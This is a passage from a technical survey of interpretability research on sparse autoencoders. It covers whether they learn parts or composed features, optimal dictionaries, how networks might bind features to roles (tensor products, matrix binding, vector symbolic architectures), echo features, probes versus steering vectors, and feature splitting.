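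Finally, Anders and colleagues trained SAEs on data in which the parts also appeared separately. 75 per cent of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, so each combination made up only 6.25 per cent of the data. More SAEs found the parts, but many still didn't, even when the parts' strengths were independent, and no learning rate or penalty weight was reliably better.

### Whether the data contained the intended parts

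Two commenters, Ali and Lawrence, questioned whether these results were failures. Ali pointed out that the SAE is trained only on points in a plane, which many pairs of axes can describe, and that nothing in the data indicates which pair the experimenters had in mind. He considered it a success that the SAEs still found four directions in two opposite pairs.

Lawrence went further and argued that the diagonals fit the data better than the intended parts do. When the strengths are equal, every point lies on a diagonal, so features along the diagonals describe the data more simply. When the strengths are independent, the points fill a square, which is still longest along its diagonals. Latents along the diagonals therefore need less total activity, and Lawrence noted that this is the same reason people expect the penalty to recover true features.

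Anders accepted the criticism of the first dataset. He wrote that its real features were not the ones he had claimed, so the SAE was not really learning composed features. He wished he had started with the second dataset, and he no longer thought that pairs drawn from two sets were the best way to study the problem. But he did not agree that learning other axes is harmless. In a language model, one might find latents for "the" in several contexts and have no obvious way to recover "the" from them. He also agreed with Ali that the experiment had not shown Till's other problem, a feature that the SAE leaves out completely, because the four latents together covered the whole plane.

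The objection is strongest when the strengths are equal. Four features that never occur together would produce exactly the same data, so the SAE isn't missing anything in the activations. When the strengths are independent, Ali's claim is too strong, because the sides of the square mark the intended axes. The horizontal and vertical positions are statistically independent, and no other pair of perpendicular axes has this property. A method that looked for independence could find the parts. In both datasets, the variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis does not single out the diagonals, although Lawrence called them the principal components. The L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' values) makes the diagonals special.

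### How common single parts must be

A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose both dictionaries reconstruct every point $(x, y)$ exactly, which the standard encoder can do in either case. The latents for parts then have a total value of $|x| + |y|$. For the diagonals, the total is

$$\frac{|x+y| + |x-y|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(|x|, |y|).$$

If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, $|x| + |y|$ averages 1. The larger of the two strengths averages 2/3, so the average sparsity penalty for the diagonals is $\sqrt{2} \times 2/3$, or about 0.94, which is only 6 per cent lower.

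An input with one part alone changes the comparison. Its strength averages 1/2, so it costs 0.5 with a latent for the part and 0.71 with the diagonals, which need two latents to produce it. If a share $p$ of inputs are like this, the parts become cheaper when

$$1 - 0.5p < 0.943 - 0.236p,$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 22 per cent. With equal strengths the threshold is about 59 per cent.

| Inputs with one part alone | Parts | Diagonals, independent strengths | Diagonals, equal strengths |
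|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 22% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

At 75 per cent, the dictionary of parts has the lower penalty in either case. The SAEs that missed the parts in these runs therefore probably got stuck during training, rather than being led by the penalty to a better solution. The calculation compares only two dictionaries and assumes exact reconstruction, which a strong penalty would prevent. But other evidence also suggests trouble in training. Commenting on the post by Anders and colleagues, Till noted that even with equal strengths, where the diagonals are clearly best, few of the SAEs learned directions exactly along them. He suspected that such tiny SAEs easily get stuck. Anders replied that, in preliminary runs, larger dictionaries trained on larger sets of features got stuck less often.

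The result also depends on which penalty we use. When the strengths vary independently, nearly every input with a colour and a shape needs two active latents in either dictionary. If the penalty counted active latents, the diagonals would not lower it for these inputs, and the parts would give a lower penalty for any input with only one part. This is consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which sets a lower bound on the number of active latents but not on their total value.

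Counting active latents still rewards mixing features when the limit on their number is badly chosen. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most SAEs in use have the limit too low.

### Larger sets and larger dictionaries

Two sets of two features are a special case because there are as many combinations as parts. Two sets of ten have 20 parts and 100 combinations, and each combination occurs only a tenth as often as the parts in it. An SAE with 20 latents could represent every part but only a fifth of the combinations. If it learned combinations, it would reconstruct most inputs badly, and the extra error would normally outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty. Anders and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to find the parts when the sets are large. A commenter pointed out that the recovery experiment by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already confirmed this.

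Anders asked whether the problem might return if two features from large sets almost always occurred together, since a score averaged over all features would hide it. The problem must return if the two never occur apart because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The diagonals had another advantage in the small experiment that they may not have in larger networks. Circle and square pointed in opposite directions in that experiment, so adding "red circle" to "red square" cancelled the shapes and left "red". If the parts are orthogonal, nothing cancels, and composed latents alone cannot reproduce parts with unequal strengths. The SAE would have to keep the latents for the parts and add latents for the combinations.

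Learning the combinations can still lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary has latents for the six individual colours and shapes as well as the nine combinations. On each object, the combined latent can cover the strength that the two parts have in common, and one of the single latents can cover the rest. With independent strengths between 0 and 1, the average penalty falls from 1 to about 0.80. Adding more latents for different proportions of red and square can lower it further, but only to about 0.77. Till had predicted that a wide SAE might use spare latents in this way instead of representing rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a similar effect for points on a circle. SAEs with an L1 penalty slightly reduced their loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a smaller part of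 it.

A later experiment, in *Broken Latents* (chanind and Till, December 2024), tested spare latents directly. It trained an SAE with eight latents on four synthetic orthogonal features, each present with strength 1 on a random 20 per cent of inputs. Of the four spare latents, two died (never became active), one duplicated another latent, and one represented a combination of two features, firing alone when both were present. The SAE therefore learned a combination even though the features were independent and usually appeared separately. But it learned only one, although it had four spare latents and every pair would have given the same gain in sparsity.

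The combination disappeared in a tied SAE, in which the encoder weights are the same as the decoder's. This SAE learned exactly four latents, one for each feature, and its other latents became inactive. In an ordinary SAE, the latent for feature 1 can have a negative encoder weight on feature 2, which switches the latent off when both features are present. A tied SAE can't do this without also putting a negative amount of feature 2 into that latent's dictionary column.

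Chanind and Till gave SAEs five latents for 20 independent features, and both kinds of SAE recovered the five features that contributed most to the reconstruction error, without mixing them. This is a weak test of Till's claim about rare features, because the five had strengths of 12 to 16, and leaving out any of them would have raised the loss far more than learning a combination could lower it. Tied SAEs did mix features when latents were scarce and some features implied others, which is probably the usual situation in a language model. Tied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B also showed signs of mixing. Chanind and Till cautioned that their toy experiments are not proofs.

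### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Experiments like these cannot easily separate the solutions that minimize the loss from those that training happens to find. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) removes the encoder, keeps the L1 penalty, and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary and latent values for a given dataset must meet.

One of them concerns pairs of latents. If latents $i$ and $j$ are sometimes both inactive, it reduces to

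$$1 - \cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{\max\{z_j : z_i = 0\}}{\operatorname{mean}(z_j)}.$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their dictionary columns, and the mean is over all inputs, including those where $z_j$ is zero. For orthogonal columns the left side is 1, so latent $j$ must reach its average value on some input where latent $i$ is inactive. Latents for "red" and "square" easily satisfy this condition if the data include red circles and blue squares. A latent that fires only when another does violates the condition unless the two columns are identical. This matters when one feature implies another.

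Meeting this condition does not mean that a dictionary has found the parts. The nine composed latents also pass, as long as some inputs contain no object. The full condition covers all the latents at once and is harder to meet. In particular, the six parts are not optimal if every object has a colour and a shape of the same fixed strength. To see why, add a small multiple of

$$(v_{\text{circle}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{triangle}}) - (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{green}} + v_{\text{blue}})$$

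to each colour direction, and subtract the same vector from each shape direction. The reconstruction of every object stays the same, but all six vectors become shorter, which lowers the penalty after we rescale them to length 1. This no longer works if some shapes have no colour or if the strengths vary independently, because the reconstructions would change.

For very wide dictionaries, Dorrell confirms a strong form of Till's argument. Suppose two latents with different directions are active on the same input. A single latent pointing along the sum of their contributions can replace them and give the same reconstruction at a lower L1 penalty, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With enough latents, the best solution therefore has at most one latent active on any input. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the constant offset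 $b$. Inputs within $\lambda/2$ of $b$ need no latent.

The coloured shapes with fixed strengths lie on nine rays, so the best wide dictionary has nine latents, one for each kind of object. If the strengths vary independently, the number of rays is unlimited and splitting can continue until every input has its own latent. A commenter on Till's post had anticipated this limit and thought it tolerable in practice because researchers can still work with features that an SAE has split. Till replied that a real encoder would struggle to stop latents with similar directions from firing together, and that rare features might still be missing.

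Dorrell's result is compatible with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, who count active latents in the worst case. Dorrell instead adds up the latents' values over a particular dataset and lets the dictionary grow with the dataset. Whether an SAE learns parts or combinations should therefore depend on how many latents it has compared with the number of common combinations, how freely the strengths vary, and whether its penalty measures total activity or the number of active latents.

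Dorrell also checked his conditions on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. He tested the 14 million ordered pairs formed from about 3,700 of its more active latents, and none broke the pairwise condition on the kind of text used in training. When he applied the same SAE to an earlier layer, 146 pairs did. Violations also appeared on French, German and computer code. The condition can therefore help detect when a dictionary no longer suits the data, but passing it is weak evidence that the latents represent parts. Composed latents can also pass, and a single input on which one latent is strongly active without the other can be enough for a pair to pass.

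## The view that parts are bound by role, which a list of features leaves out

Plain addition gives "duck on capybara" and "capybara on duck" the same vector, so no method could tell the two scenes apart from the activations. A network that distinguishes them must do more than add the parts. On the third view, it binds each part to a role, and even an SAE with one perfectly accurate latent for each part leaves out this binding.

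The problem also arises for unordered scenes, as with the six-unit code for coloured shapes. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use the example of a red apple and a green pear, which have the same sum as a green apple and a red pear, to explain what neuroscientists call the superposition catastrophe. Here "superposition" simply means adding patterns together. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures what is missing by the conditional mutual information

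$$I(O; Z \mid F),$$

where $Z$ is the representation, $F$ is the set of features in the scene and $O$ is the set of objects. It is the number of bits that the representation adds about the objects for someone who already knows the features. If the two fruit scenes are equally likely, there is one bit to gain, and the plain sum provides none of it.

A local code does provide that bit, but it needs a unit for every combination. A network can therefore use composed features to bind parts to roles, though the sparsity penalty can also create them.

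### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known version of this objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They directed it at connectionism, which tries to explain the mind with networks of simple units. They compared connectionism with what they called Classical theories, in which thinking operates on symbols much as a computer program does. Both sides agreed that mental states represent the world, but Classical theories make two further claims. The first is that complex representations literally contain simpler ones, and their meaning depends on what those parts mean and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure.

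Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape and follows a single rule, to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The rule works for any P and Q. In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the machine would run the same way if someone changed the labels. Spreading each node over many units doesn't give it the missing parts, because the individual units do not represent A or B. Similarly, in Olah's high-distributed code, the pattern for a red square contains no pattern for "red".

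Their main argument was that thought is systematic, meaning that being able to think one thing comes with being able to think related things. For example, anyone who can think that a duck is on a capybara can also think that a capybara is on a duck. A Classical theory explains this easily because the two thoughts have the same constituents and the same form. In a network with one node per thought, either node could exist without the other, so systematicity would be a coincidence.

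Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a Classical system. *Systematicity redux* describes the result as a dilemma for connectionists. Their theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it does explain systematicity by implementing a Classical system, it is not an alternative to the Classical theory.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure, so this could not be the main disagreement. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a general method for representing structure, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He agreed that networks need to represent objects like sentences and trees, but did not think they should process them by applying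 symbolic rules one after another. When *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) appeared, it was still unclear whether the connectionist models proposed by then met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, defend a position similar to Smolensky's called limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly.

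Interpretability researchers can ask what an SAE would find in a network that binds its parts even if the dilemma is unresolved. Wattenberg and Viégas worked out the answer for several binding schemes.

### Matrix binding

The smallest change to plain addition is the rule that Andreas used for pairs of objects, with a different matrix for each position. If $x$ represents the animal on top and $y$ the animal underneath, the representation of the pair is

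$$r = Ax + By.$$

Swapping the duck and the capybara changes $r$ by $(A - B)(v_{\text{duck}} - v_{\text{capybara}})$, up to sign, which is almost never zero for two randomly chosen matrices. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations and the concept directions $v_i$ are nearly orthogonal, then the directions $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are all nearly orthogonal too. We can then tell whether a duck is on top from the inner product $\langle r, Av_{\text{duck}}\rangle$, and whether one is underneath from $\langle r, Bv_{\text{duck}}\rangle$.

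To see what an SAE would learn, write $x$ and $y$ as sums over the same $m$ concepts, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_i$:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,(Av_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,(Bv_i).$$

This is a sparse sum over $2m$ fixed directions, the kind of data the first view assumes. A capable method should therefore recover all $2m$ directions. With 1,000 concepts, it would return 2,000 latents, including one for a duck on top and one for a duck underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call such directions echo features because they stand for the same concept in different roles.

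Binding in this way requires few extra dimensions. Suppose there are a million concepts and each animal has 100 active features. By the formula $k\log(n/k)$, with natural logarithms and the constants set to one, the plain sum $x + y$ needs about 1,700 dimensions and the bound version about 1,840. Most of these dimensions are needed because 200 features are active at once, and the number needed grows as more items are added.

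Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a component that resembles matrix binding. Their attention heads copy information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) shows that when a head copies a feature with direction $d_f$, the feature arrives along

$$W_O W_V\, d_f.$$

The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ are fixed after training, and the attention weights control only how much of the feature arrives. A "duck" feature copied from an earlier word could therefore have a different direction from the current word's "duck" feature. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the resemblance is not exact. Each head's combined matrix has low rank, so it cannot carry every feature, and it need not change a feature's direction by much. A head that left directions unchanged would produce no echoes, but its output would not show which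 token a feature came from.

Matrices can also encode nested structures. A parent with two children can have the vector $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, and each child's vector can be built by the same rule. A concept then has a different direction at each position in the tree, since $M_1M_2$ and $M_2M_1$ are generally different matrices. Three levels of branching give eight positions at the bottom, so 1,000 concepts could have 8,000 echoes.

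### Tensor products

Smolensky's scheme gives each role a vector as well. The tensor product of a filler and a role consists of every entry of the filler multiplied by every entry of the role, and a structure is the sum of the products for all its filler-role pairs. To see how this works, let "duck" be $(1, 2)$, "capybara" $(2, 1)$, "top" $(1, 1)$ and "bottom" $(1, -1)$. A duck on a capybara is then

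$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A capybara on a duck has the same entries with the columns' signs arranged differently:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

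Plain addition would give $(3, 3)$ in both cases.

We can find out which animal is on top by unbinding. This requires a vector whose inner product with "top" is 1 and with "bottom" is 0, such as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Multiplying the first matrix by it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\1/2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the duck. The vector $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ gives $(2, 1)$, the capybara. No single entry of the matrix belongs to either animal or either role, yet the recovery is exact. As Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note, suitable unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. With three roles in two dimensions they could not be, and some fillers would leak into one another's readings.

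Wattenberg and Viégas also consider using the product without role vectors, by multiplying the two items directly. The representation is $r = xy^{\top}$, and multiplying it by $y$ recovers $x$ up to its length, because $ry = \lVert y\rVert^2 x$. For the duck on the capybara, the matrix has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$. Multiplying it by the capybara's vector gives $(5, 10)$, which is five times the duck's vector.

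This has a much larger effect on the dictionary. Writing $x$ and $y$ as sums over $m$ concepts again gives

$$r = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i v_j^{\top}.$$

The additive pieces are now pairs of concepts, so $m$ concepts give up to $m^2$ possible features, or 1,000,000 for 1,000 concepts. More features are also active at once. If the duck and the capybara have ten active features each, a plain sum has 20 terms and the product has 100.

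The million is an upper limit, since many pairs never occur. There may also be a direction for the duck itself. If the vectors $y$ have a nonzero average $\bar y$, part of every representation with a duck on top lies along $v_{\text{duck}}\,\bar y^{\top}$, and a small SAE could learn a latent for "duck on something". A larger SAE might split it into "duck on capybara", "duck on log" and so on, which would look like ordinary feature splitting. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a related case in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, which had one latent for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Till explained such latents by saying that the SAE had combined separate features. But if the network multiplies its parts, the combinations are already in the activations.

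### Compressed products

The outer product of two vectors with 4,096 entries each has almost 17 million entries, far more than the activations that have to hold it. Much of the research on vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols and structures as long vectors, is about avoiding this growth. One method is circular convolution, which adds the entries along each wrapped diagonal of the outer product matrix. For the duck and the capybara, this reduces the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$ to $(2+2,\, 1+4)$, or $(4, 5)$.

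The bound vector has no more entries than each of its parts, so one can bind it again. However, as *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) notes, circular convolution is commutative, so a capybara on a duck also gives $(4, 5)$. To tell the scenes apart, the network has to bind each animal to a role vector or reorder the entries of one animal's vector. Unbinding is also approximate. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), which promotes a rival scheme, points out that the noise grows with the number of bindings in the sum. The usual remedy, described in *Attention as Binding* (2025), is to search a list of known vectors for the one most similar to the noisy result.

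If an SAE is trained on circular convolutions of two concepts, 1,000 concepts give up to 500,500 possible directions. This is about half the number for the outer product, because convolving two concepts in either order gives the same vector. If the network instead binds each concept to one of two fixed roles, there are 2,000 directions, as with matrix binding, because convolving with a fixed vector is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix.

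Another scheme uses long lists of zeros and ones and computes $r = x \oplus P(y)$, where $P$ shuffles the entries of $y$ and $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Anyone who knows $x$ can recover $y$ exactly from $r$, but if $x$ stands for "duck", then "duck" might have no direction. If each bit of $P(y)$ is 1 half the time, independently of $x$, then $P(y)$ flips half of the duck's bits on average. Each bit of $r$ is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not there is a duck, and no linear probe could find the duck unless we know what the duck is sitting on. Wattenberg and Viégas do not think such dense binary codes are an obvious fit for current networks.

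### Pointers and identifiers

A language model has a separate activation vector for each token, so it can also bind two items without putting both in the same vector. In the phrase "the duck sits on the capybara", the vector for "duck" could contain a pointer to the position of "capybara". Wattenberg and Viégas write this as

$$r = t_i + A_r\, p_j,$$

where $t_i$ is the vector for "duck", $p_j$ represents the position of "capybara", and $A_r$ is a matrix for the relation "sits on". There is a limited number of positions, so an SAE could learn a latent for each, such as "sits on the item at position 6". But nothing in that latent, or in any other latent active on the token, would say what is at position 6. A researcher would have to look it up in another activation vector.

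A network might also give related tokens the same identifier, much as a database uses a customer number to link an order to an address. Let $A_{\text{id}}$ be a matrix that extracts the identifier from a token's vector. Two tokens belong together if

$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2.$$

In "the yellow duck and the brown capybara", for example, "yellow" and "duck" would share one identifier and "brown" and "capybara" another. The identifiers only have to differ within the sentence, so they could be effectively random from one sentence to the next. No direction would then consistently represent "belongs to the duck". An SAE could leave the identifiers out, which would make its reconstruction worse, or it could use latents to cover the space they occupy. Those latents would be active on a large share of tokens and would not correspond to any property of the text.

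Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionary-learning methods on differences between token vectors. This could work for a relation that adds a consistent offset. It is less promising for identifiers, because the difference between two matching identifiers is close to zero. Inactive latents for that part of the space would then indicate binding, and a researcher would have to know which latents to check.

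### Duplicated and hidden features

Wattenberg and Viégas group these problems into two kinds. The first, feature multiplicity, is a kind of false positive in which a method returns several directions for one concept. Each direction may be real and useful, but the dictionary doesn't show that they represent the same concept. Someone counting latents might conclude that the network has 2,000 concepts when it has 1,000, each used in two roles.

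The second, which they call dark matter, is a false negative. Sometimes the information has no stable direction, as with random identifiers. In other cases a direction exists but is active too rarely for the method to learn it. In their example network, "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough to find, but "inspiring architecture" is not.

How serious this is depends on how often the concepts occur. If two concepts each occur in one input out of 1,000, independently, their combination occurs once in a million. The 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would contain about 8,000 examples, which might be enough. If each concept occurs once in 100,000 inputs, the expected number of examples is less than one. A researcher could still discover the missing combination by working out the multiplication rule from more common pairs, but a standard SAE cannot.

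Wattenberg and Viégas hope that if the dictionary contains combinations, researchers could factor them into parts automatically. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) moves partly in this direction by building latents from smaller components with an approximation of logical AND. It reports more interpretable latents, but its tests cover only mid-sized transformers, and its toy experiment is mainly a sanity check of the design.

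### Predicting and controlling

Several researchers have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour from a network's activations is not the best one to add or subtract to change that behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that echo features could be one reason. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

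If toxic content has the direction $v$ before this layer, then after the layer $v$ represents toxicity in the current token and $Av$ represents toxicity in the previous token. Suppose someone trains a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless function word. The probe will learn $Av$, because $v$ never appears at that token, and it may predict toxic output very well.

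Subtracting $Av$ may not make the output less toxic. Suppose the next layer computes a toxicity score of 0.9 times the strength of $v$ plus 0.1 times the strength of $Av$. On a token where both strengths are 1, removing $Av$ lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, while removing $v$ lowers it to 0.1. In general, the best intervention would be some mixture $c_1v + c_2Av$, and finding it would require experiments on the network.

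Other things can cause the same gap. A probe may simply rely on a correlation that plays no causal part in the behaviour, as Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge. Garg and colleagues also prove that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that best reads it can be almost perpendicular, with no binding involved. For example, let two features have the almost parallel directions $v_1 = (0.1, 0.995)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. A probe that reads the first and ignores the second is $p = (10, 0)$, since $\langle p, v_1\rangle = 1$ and $\langle p, v_2\rangle = 0$. But

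$$p = 100\,v_1 - 99.5\,v_2,$$

so adding $p$ to an activation would greatly increase the first feature and reduce the second by almost as much. The probe in this example is ten times as long as $v_1$. Garg and colleagues show that if both vectors must have a length close to 1, they must also point in nearly the same direction.

A more general reason not to treat the two as the same kind of object is that they transform differently. If we change the coordinates of the activations by an invertible matrix $M$, a vector $v$ that we add to them becomes $Mv$, but a probe $p$ must become $(M^{-1})^{\top}p$ to give the same readings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that one cannot equate probe weights with steering vectors (vectors added to change behaviour) without assuming additional structure, such as a particular way of measuring angles. A gap between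 prediction and control is therefore weak evidence for echo features. Stronger evidence would be a single matrix that relates the predictive direction to the controlling one for many different concepts.

### When there are only a few roles

The difference between 2,000 features and a million comes from what the network multiplies. In Smolensky's scheme, each filler is multiplied by a role, and if the roles are fixed, this is just a form of matrix binding. To see this in the duck example, stack the two columns of each matrix into a single list of four numbers. A filler $f$ on top becomes $(f, f)$ and the same filler on the bottom becomes $(f, -f)$. In other words,

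$$A = \begin{pmatrix} I\\ I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} I\\ -I\end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The duck has the direction $(1, 2, 1, 2)$ on top and $(1, 2, -1, -2)$ on the bottom.

With $m$ fillers and $q$ roles there are at most $mq$ directions, and the activation is still a sparse sum of them. The count reaches a million only when every concept can be a role for every other concept, so that $q = m$. With only a few roles, such as the subject, verb and object of a sentence, binding by role does not prevent an SAE from finding the features.

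Zhang and McCoy give some support for this in real models. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which gives 159 filler-role pairs, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". For each of six models, they fitted a tensor product to the sentence representations. They then used its role and filler vectors to calculate the weights of an SAE with one latent per pair. The table compares these constructed SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same representations. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained. Quality is the probability that a latent is more active when its concept is present than when it is absent, so 50 per cent is chance.

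| Model | Reconstruction, TopK | Reconstruction, constructed | Quality, TopK | Quality, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 0.929 | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 0.968 | 92.6% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 0.916 | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.993 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.984 | 0.982 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 0.985 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

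So a dictionary of echoes exists that describes these representations well. If the models multiplied subjects by objects, there would be 5,929 pairs of occupations to represent, and it would be surprising if 159 latents explained over 90 per cent of the variance. The trained SAEs matched the concepts less well, but unlike the constructed SAEs, they were not given the concepts in advance. The sentences also all had the same structure, and the roles are much less clear in ordinary text.

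### The link between echoes

Even a dictionary with a feature for every filler-role pair would leave out how the pairs are related. In a network that binds systematically, "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler, while "actor as subject" and "chef as subject" share a role. An SAE represents the three pairs as separate columns, without marking what they share. The connectionist machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe works the same way, because its nodes have compound labels but no parts. An SAE could therefore make a network with constituent structure look like one without it.

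McCoy and colleagues distinguish systematic binding from a set of atomic concepts such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". They think language models are unlikely to use the atomic version because it would require an independent representation for every combination of a word and a position. The difficulty is learning the combinations rather than storing them. The activations contain the same number of directions, with the same interference, whether the network generates them by a rule or memorises each one. But a network that memorises them would need examples of "walrus as object" to learn its direction, while a network with a rule could derive it from "walrus as subject" and the two roles. McCoy and colleagues test for this difference by fitting a tensor product with some filler-role pairs left out and checking whether it predicts the missing pairs.

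Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for the link in existing dictionaries. If one linear transformation paired up enough apparently redundant latents, they would regard this as strong evidence for echoes. The number of pairs would have to be very large, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions some matrix will map any 1,000 linearly independent directions to any other 1,000, so a perfect fit for 1,000 pairs would not be evidence of echoes. Testing the matrix on held-out pairs might not help either, because if the directions are nearly orthogonal, a matrix fitted to some of them is almost unconstrained on the rest. A more convincing test would take the matrix from the network itself, for instance the $W_OW_V$ of an attention head, and check whether it maps latents to their supposed echoes.

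### The tests that remain to be run

Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. They propose creating synthetic versions of matrix binding, vector symbolic architectures and other mechanisms, and applying dictionary learning to the results. No later work appears to have done this. Zhang and McCoy come closest, but they studied trained models whose true features nobody knows.

For matrix binding, the missing experiment would probably succeed in the simplest case. If $A$ and $B$ are random and the two items are independent, the data are sums of random directions, like the data from which Sharkey and colleagues recovered 512 features in 2022. Success is less certain if the items depend on each other. If ducks usually sit on capybaras, the sparsity penalty may favour a single latent for the pair, and the SAE would then miss the parts as well as the link between echoes.

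A small experiment could check the other schemes' predictions. With 100 concepts, an SAE should need about 200 latents if the scheme binds concepts to two fixed roles, but up to 10,000 if it multiplies concepts together directly. If the scheme uses random identifiers, adding latents should never produce one that tracks which items belong together.

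## Whether there is one correct set of parts to find

If activations are sums of a network's own features, those features are the correct set to find, and good methods should converge on them. But if sparsity leads an SAE to merge parts, the latents it learns will depend on how many it has room for, and no size is obviously right. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (different runs find the same set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones). An SAE can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, the nine composed latents for coloured shapes could be unique and complete without being atomic.

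### Splitting as dictionaries grow

Doubts about a single correct set began with feature splitting. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, an SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes readable text, which the researchers discovered only by decoding the strings.

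These splits matched differences in what the network predicts. A run of digits in base64 normally forms a single token, so the next token rarely starts with a digit. The latent for digits lowers the probability of tokens that start with a digit. The general latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of "denominator" and "remainder". A narrower one for abstract algebra raises "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for field theory raises "Lagrangian".

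Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would find an idealised set of true features, many of them in tight clusters, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, the exact number of latents would matter less. However, the latents did not form a neat tree, because some merged as the dictionary grew. Dorrell's result is also a problem for the conjecture, because with an L1 penalty an unlimited dictionary can keep splitting latents until every input has its own.

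Some splits have no apparent meaning. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Whether the recipient's name comes first or second is a binary property of these sentences. SAEs trained on activations from this task tended to learn many more than two latents for binary concepts, and the splits had no clear interpretation. Makelov and colleagues called this over-splitting and reproduced it in toy models.

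They also built dictionaries directly from labels for the two names and their order. These approximated the activations well and gave better control over the model's answers than the SAEs did. The SAEs therefore failed to find a good dictionary of familiar parts that existed for this task. At least some splitting seems to come from the method rather than the network.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

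Leask and colleagues developed a technique called stitching to test what a larger SAE adds. An SAE's output is the sum of its latents' contributions, so one can add the contribution of a large SAE's latent to a small SAE's output. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information that the small SAE lacked. If the error rises, the small SAE probably already had that information, and the sum now counts it twice. In that case, one also removes the corresponding latents from the small SAE when adding the new one.

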